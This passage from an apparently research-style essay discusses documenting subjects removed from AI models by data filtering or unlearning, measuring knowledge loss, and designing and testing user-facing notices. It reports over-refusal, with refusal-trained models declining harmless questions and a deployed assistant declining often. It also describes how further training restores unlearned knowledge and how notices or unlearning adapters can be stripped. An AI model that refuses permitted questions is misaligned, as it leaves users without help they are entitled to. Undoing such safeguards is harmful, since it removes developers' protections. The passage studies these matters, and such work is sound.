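Extending the forms has precedents. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards for Better Security* (2025) argues that datasheets already cover some of what security specialists need, so a few extra questions would be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using datasheets to record decisions about missing data, so that the next user doesn't have to reconstruct them. It addresses blank cells in tables, but someone who builds a study assistant on a filtered model has the same problem on a larger scale.

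A dedicated field for removed subjects in model documentation would probably work better than general encouragement to mention filters. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) reports that certain kinds of information were usually present on sites whose forms had a place for them and rarely present on other sites. Missing values were documented for every dataset sampled on one site and for none on another. Companies that host models could therefore improve disclosure a lot by adding one field to their forms.

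The box should require an answer even when the developer removed nothing, because readers otherwise can't distinguish that developer from one that didn't disclose what it removed. Gebru and colleagues worded their questions to discourage a plain yes or no because they wanted detail, but a plain "none" would be useful here.

Where the form lists a removed subject also matters. When Gebru and colleagues tested their questions on product teams, they found that teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics in a separate section, so they moved these questions into the sections on the relevant stages of work. A model card has a place for safety measures under "Ethical Considerations", near the end. Writers and readers would find it harder to skip a removed subject if it were listed beside the training data or the limitations.

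A developer could still fill in the box dishonestly. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card's reliability depends on the people who write it, and they suggest combining cards with other checks, such as outside audits.

### Measuring the loss on neighbouring subjects

The entry for neighbouring subjects would take the most work, but it is the one the student needs most. The target's name describes only what the developer meant to remove. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist discarded far more than that, and removing viral proteins affected some virus families much more than others.

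To measure the loss, a developer has to compare two versions of the model that differ only in the filter, and test both on a series of subjects at increasing distances from the target. For multiple-choice tests, one simple measure is

share of knowledge lost = (score without filter − score with filter) ÷ (score without filter − score from guessing)

Anthropic used the same calculation to get its figure of 33% for the experiment by Chen and colleagues. For O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter, the calculation gives a loss of about 9% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

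A broad test can't replace separate results for each neighbouring subject. Suppose a test covers 50 subjects equally, and the filter removes everything the model knew about one of them, so its accuracy there falls from 45% to the 25% expected from guessing. The overall score drops by only 0.4 points, which most readers would dismiss as noise. Mitchell and colleagues' reason for reporting results by group applies here with little change. One of their sample model cards compares two versions of a program for detecting toxic comments, and shows that the earlier version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" and that the later one did better.

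The developer would need about 370 questions per subject to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in score from 45% to 35% at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer would be enough if the analysis compared the two models' answers question by question. Multiple-choice tests also can't detect written answers that are true but leave out well-known research, so experts would have to read a sample of written answers from both models.

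After unlearning, a developer can easily measure what a model lost by comparing it with the version from before the procedure. If the developer filtered the training data instead, the same comparison requires training a second model. The developer could train a small pair of models, one with the filter and one without, and state in the model card that the figures come from them, although the losses might differ in the full-sized model.

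A developer could also choose which neighbouring subjects to test by how much their wording overlaps with that of the removed subject. *BLADE* compared the wording of the forget and retain sets in several tests of unlearning, on a scale where 1 means almost identical use of words. A collection of BBC news articles scored 0.957 and a set from the Harry Potter books scored 0.391. On a combined measure of forgetting and retained knowledge, the paper's method scored 0.544 on the news and 0.818 on the books, and most other methods also did worse on the news. The researchers suspect that the overlap is responsible. Public health writing about viruses shares a lot of vocabulary with dual-use virology, so it should be among the first subjects tested.

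### Four ways to attach a notice to an answer

The student may never open a model card, so some notice has to appear in the chat. There are at least four ways to do this. One of them, replacing empty output with a standard reply, comes from the literature more or less as described here. Published work offers only parts of some of the others.

A developer could train the model to recognise the removed subject and add a notice to its answers. The training examples would need only questions and notices, not hazardous answers, so they shouldn't restore much of what the filter removed. Gu and colleagues' ReVa and Rathi and Radford's refusal training show that models can learn something similar, though ReVa trains a model only to admit ignorance, without explaining that a developer caused it. Notices might share both methods' failures. ReVa's models missed many relevant questions, and Rathi and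 Radford's declined many harmless ones after whole-document filtering. A model could easily miss or needlessly flag a question that only touches the removed subject, such as one about protecting poultry workers.

Another approach starts from models that produce nonsense about a removed subject. The method in *BLADE* trains a model to be uncertain about the forget set, but only up to a point. For each token, the training penalty is

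penalty = max(0, τ × log V − H)

V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, and H, the entropy, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability among them. The researchers set τ to 0.7, so the penalty disappears once the model reaches 70% of the greatest possible uncertainty. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is about as uncertain as a random choice among 3,800 tokens. The model then sometimes produces strings of tokens that aren't language. The researchers suggest that a developer could convert these into a standard "I don't know" as the model writes, without bringing back the suppressed knowledge.

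A program could do this by watching for long runs of extreme uncertainty, which ordinary writing should rarely trigger. But this works only if the model produces nonsense. A filtered model hasn't been trained to be uncertain and can write fluently about wild birds and poultry, so the program would find nothing to replace. Even an unlearned model, if asked a question that partly concerns the removed subject, might give a sound answer from the knowledge it retains, with no notice that anything is missing. The researchers tested the method on invented biographies, books, news and private data, and acknowledge that they haven't tried it on a whole field such as unsafe biology. A developer would also do better to replace the nonsense with a sentence naming the removed subject, since "I don't know" doesn't explain the gap.

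A separate classifier could read each question and attach a notice when the subject is close to a removed one. Anthropic's visible limits on Claude Fable 5 show that companies can run such a system at scale, although those notices report a switch to another model. The classifier suits filtered models because it doesn't depend on what the model knows or how it behaves. The developer may already have one from filtering the documents, though it would need retraining on short questions. Its main weakness is that it judges the subject of the question, which is only a rough guide to whether filtering changed the answer. For borderline questions, it could attach a milder notice, such as "This answer may be affected."

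The simplest method is a permanent notice about removed subjects in the interface, next to the model's name or knowledge cutoff. It appears whatever the user asks, and nobody can learn anything by probing it. But users have to remember the notice and decide for themselves whether it applies, and participants in Enke's experiment often neglected numbers that they knew were hidden from them.

| Design | On a filtered model | If anyone can alter the model | If the question only touches the subject |
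|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to give a notice | Possible, but may miss questions or flag harmless ones | Further training can remove the notice | Unpredictable |
| Standard reply in place of empty output | Fails when the model writes fluently | The host can leave out the conversion, and the user sees nonsense | Often no notice |
| Separate classifier | Works if the classifier is accurate | The host can leave the classifier out | Depends on the threshold, and a milder notice is possible |
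| Statement in the interface | Works, but users may forget it | The host can leave the statement out | Same statement, and the user has to judge |

Anyone who can download and alter a model can remove any of these notices. Removing a notice doesn't restore filtered knowledge, so later users get the same gaps without the explanation. With unlearned models, the removed knowledge may also return. *BLADE* reports that further training on the forget set lowered its models' combined score for forgetting and usefulness by 69% on average. It also notes that its method puts all its changes in a small set of added parameters, and that switching these off leaves the original model intact. This lets a developer undo a mistake, but if the developer releases the added parameters as a separate file, anyone can switch them off.

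Releasing the classifier with an open model is also risky because someone could run it over public text to find documents like the ones the developer removed. For open models, the most practical places for a notice are probably the download page and a default system message naming the removed subject. A company that builds on the model can delete the message, but would have to do so deliberately.

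### What the notice could tell the student

The four notices in the table, all invented, could accompany the answer about wild birds and poultry.

| Notice | What the student gets | What someone planning harm gets |
|---|---|---|
| "The developer removed some subjects from this model's training data." | A reason for general caution, but no idea whether it applies here | Nothing useful |
| "The developer removed some research on dangerous uses of biology." | A hint, if she connects it with her question | Something he could have guessed |
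| "The developer removed much of the research on how viruses spread between species. This answer may leave out published findings." | A clear reason not to rely on the model's silence | Confirmation that the developer worries about this area, and that he needs another source |
| "The developer removed research on how avian influenza could become transmissible between mammals. Such research exists. For current risks, see the World Health Organization or your national public health agency." | The fact that she was missing, and a place to go | Confirmation that the developer considers this particular question hazardous |

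How much a notice discloses can greatly change the student's estimate. In the earlier example, she put the chance that a finding exists at 9.5% after an unexplained silence. If the vaguest notice made her think there was a one-in-four chance that the developer had filtered her subject, her estimate would rise to 24%. A notice that named the subject would raise it to about 49%, and one that stated that the research exists would remove the need to estimate.

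The most specific notice does little harm here because the influenza research is already well known, but a notice that named an obscure technique could create an attention hazard by pointing people to it. A developer could avoid this by naming only broad subjects from a short published list. Someone who asked hundreds of questions would then learn only where the boundaries between those subjects lie, not which technique the developer feared most.

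The referral can be specific even when the subject is broad. For example, public health bodies publish assessments of avian influenza risk for people who want to prevent an outbreak. These won't answer every question. If the student is writing an essay about the scientific controversy, she may learn more from a library or a history of the dispute, and a developer could mention those too. Referring an attacker to a public health agency helps him little, because he could have found it in seconds.

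For most subjects, the best choice is probably a notice that names the broad subject, warns about missing findings, and includes a referral.

### Too many notices

People who see many irrelevant warnings may stop reading them (warning fatigue). They may also lose confidence in the model, as AVA-AI's users did when it often declined to answer.

Another problem with putting a notice on every biology answer is that it would appear whether or not the filter had changed the answer, so even a student who read it carefully could not tell whether the answer she was reading was affected. A permanent statement in the interface would give her the same information and be less annoying.

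When a filter affects few answers, even a fairly accurate classifier can produce mostly irrelevant notices, because small error rates on the many unaffected answers add up. Suppose users ask 1,000 biology questions, and the filter has materially changed 20 of the answers. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 will attach 18 useful notices and 49 useless ones, so only about 27% of the notices will be useful. The false-alarm rate would have to be below about 1.8% for most notices to be useful.

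A developer could show the notice once per conversation, and again only if the user moved on to a different removed subject. It could also limit notices on individual answers to subjects where the figures in the model card show a large loss, and rely on the permanent statement for the rest. Both approaches would miss some gaps, but users would be more likely to take the notices seriously.

### Testing whether a notice works

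A developer that adds notices should be able to show that they appear when they should. A test of a different kind of disclosure provides a useful pattern. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models documents that contradicted the models' existing knowledge, then checked whether their answers disclosed the conflict to the user.

Luo and colleagues started with 150 difficult exam questions in psychology, economics and health. They kept the 86 that had a plausible wrong answer but that every model could still get right at least 80% of the time. A language model then wrote convincing documents in support of the wrong answers, in styles ranging from a social media post to a scientific article. In a multiple-choice version, only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict. When the researchers embedded the documents in realistic tasks,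 such as drafting a leaflet, the models flagged nearly all the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

These results don't predict how filtered models will behave, because Luo and colleagues chose questions whose answers the models knew, and a filtered model has no knowledge of a removed subject for a document to contradict. But their scoring scheme, which builds on the framework by Clark and colleagues, adapts well. The left column of the table lists the six behaviours they score, and the right column shows them adapted to removed subjects.

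| Behaviour that Luo and colleagues score | Equivalent for a removed subject |
|---|---|
| Attempts the task | Answers the part of the question that it can |
| Flags the conflict | States that the developer removed material on the subject |
| Offers an alternative if it refuses | Names another place to look |
| Corrects the false claim | Doesn't fill the gap with invented findings |
| Makes clear what comes from the document and what from the model | Makes clear that the gap comes from the developer and not from the state of science |
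| Lets the reader verify the claim | Gives the reader enough to search for the missing research |

The test would also need a way to decide which answers should carry a notice, and the two models used to measure the loss could provide one. A question would count as affected by the filter if the unfiltered model mentions a well-known finding in at least 80% of its attempts and the filtered model usually leaves it out. Luo and colleagues used the same 80% threshold for knowledge. Notices on affected questions would count as successes, and notices on other questions as false alarms. Many of the other questions should be about subjects close to the removed ones, where mistakes are most likely.

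Luo and colleagues also ran their models on documents that supported the correct answers, and found that the models occasionally reported a conflict that wasn't there. A test of notices should check for false alarms at least as carefully. With 86 affected questions, a measured success rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 points, which is good enough for a first test. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1.8% is harder, because the developer would need about 165 unaffected questions without a single false alarm.

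Scoring should count only notices that the user can see. Three of the five models that Luo and colleagues tested noted the conflict more often in their reasoning, the working that a model writes before its answer, than in the answer itself. Chat interfaces often hide that working, so users may not see a notice there. Experts should also check some of the scoring by hand. Luo and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and the automated grader in IatroBench missed most of the harmful omissions.

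A notice may have no effect on the reader even when it appears at the right time. To test for warning fatigue, researchers could give participants a series of 30 biology answers, some with notices. Most of the notices would be relevant for one group and false alarms for another. Everyone would get the same last answer, which would omit a well-known finding and carry a notice. If the group with more false alarms were less likely to look for another source after that answer, the difference would show how much the earlier false alarms had weakened the notice's effect.
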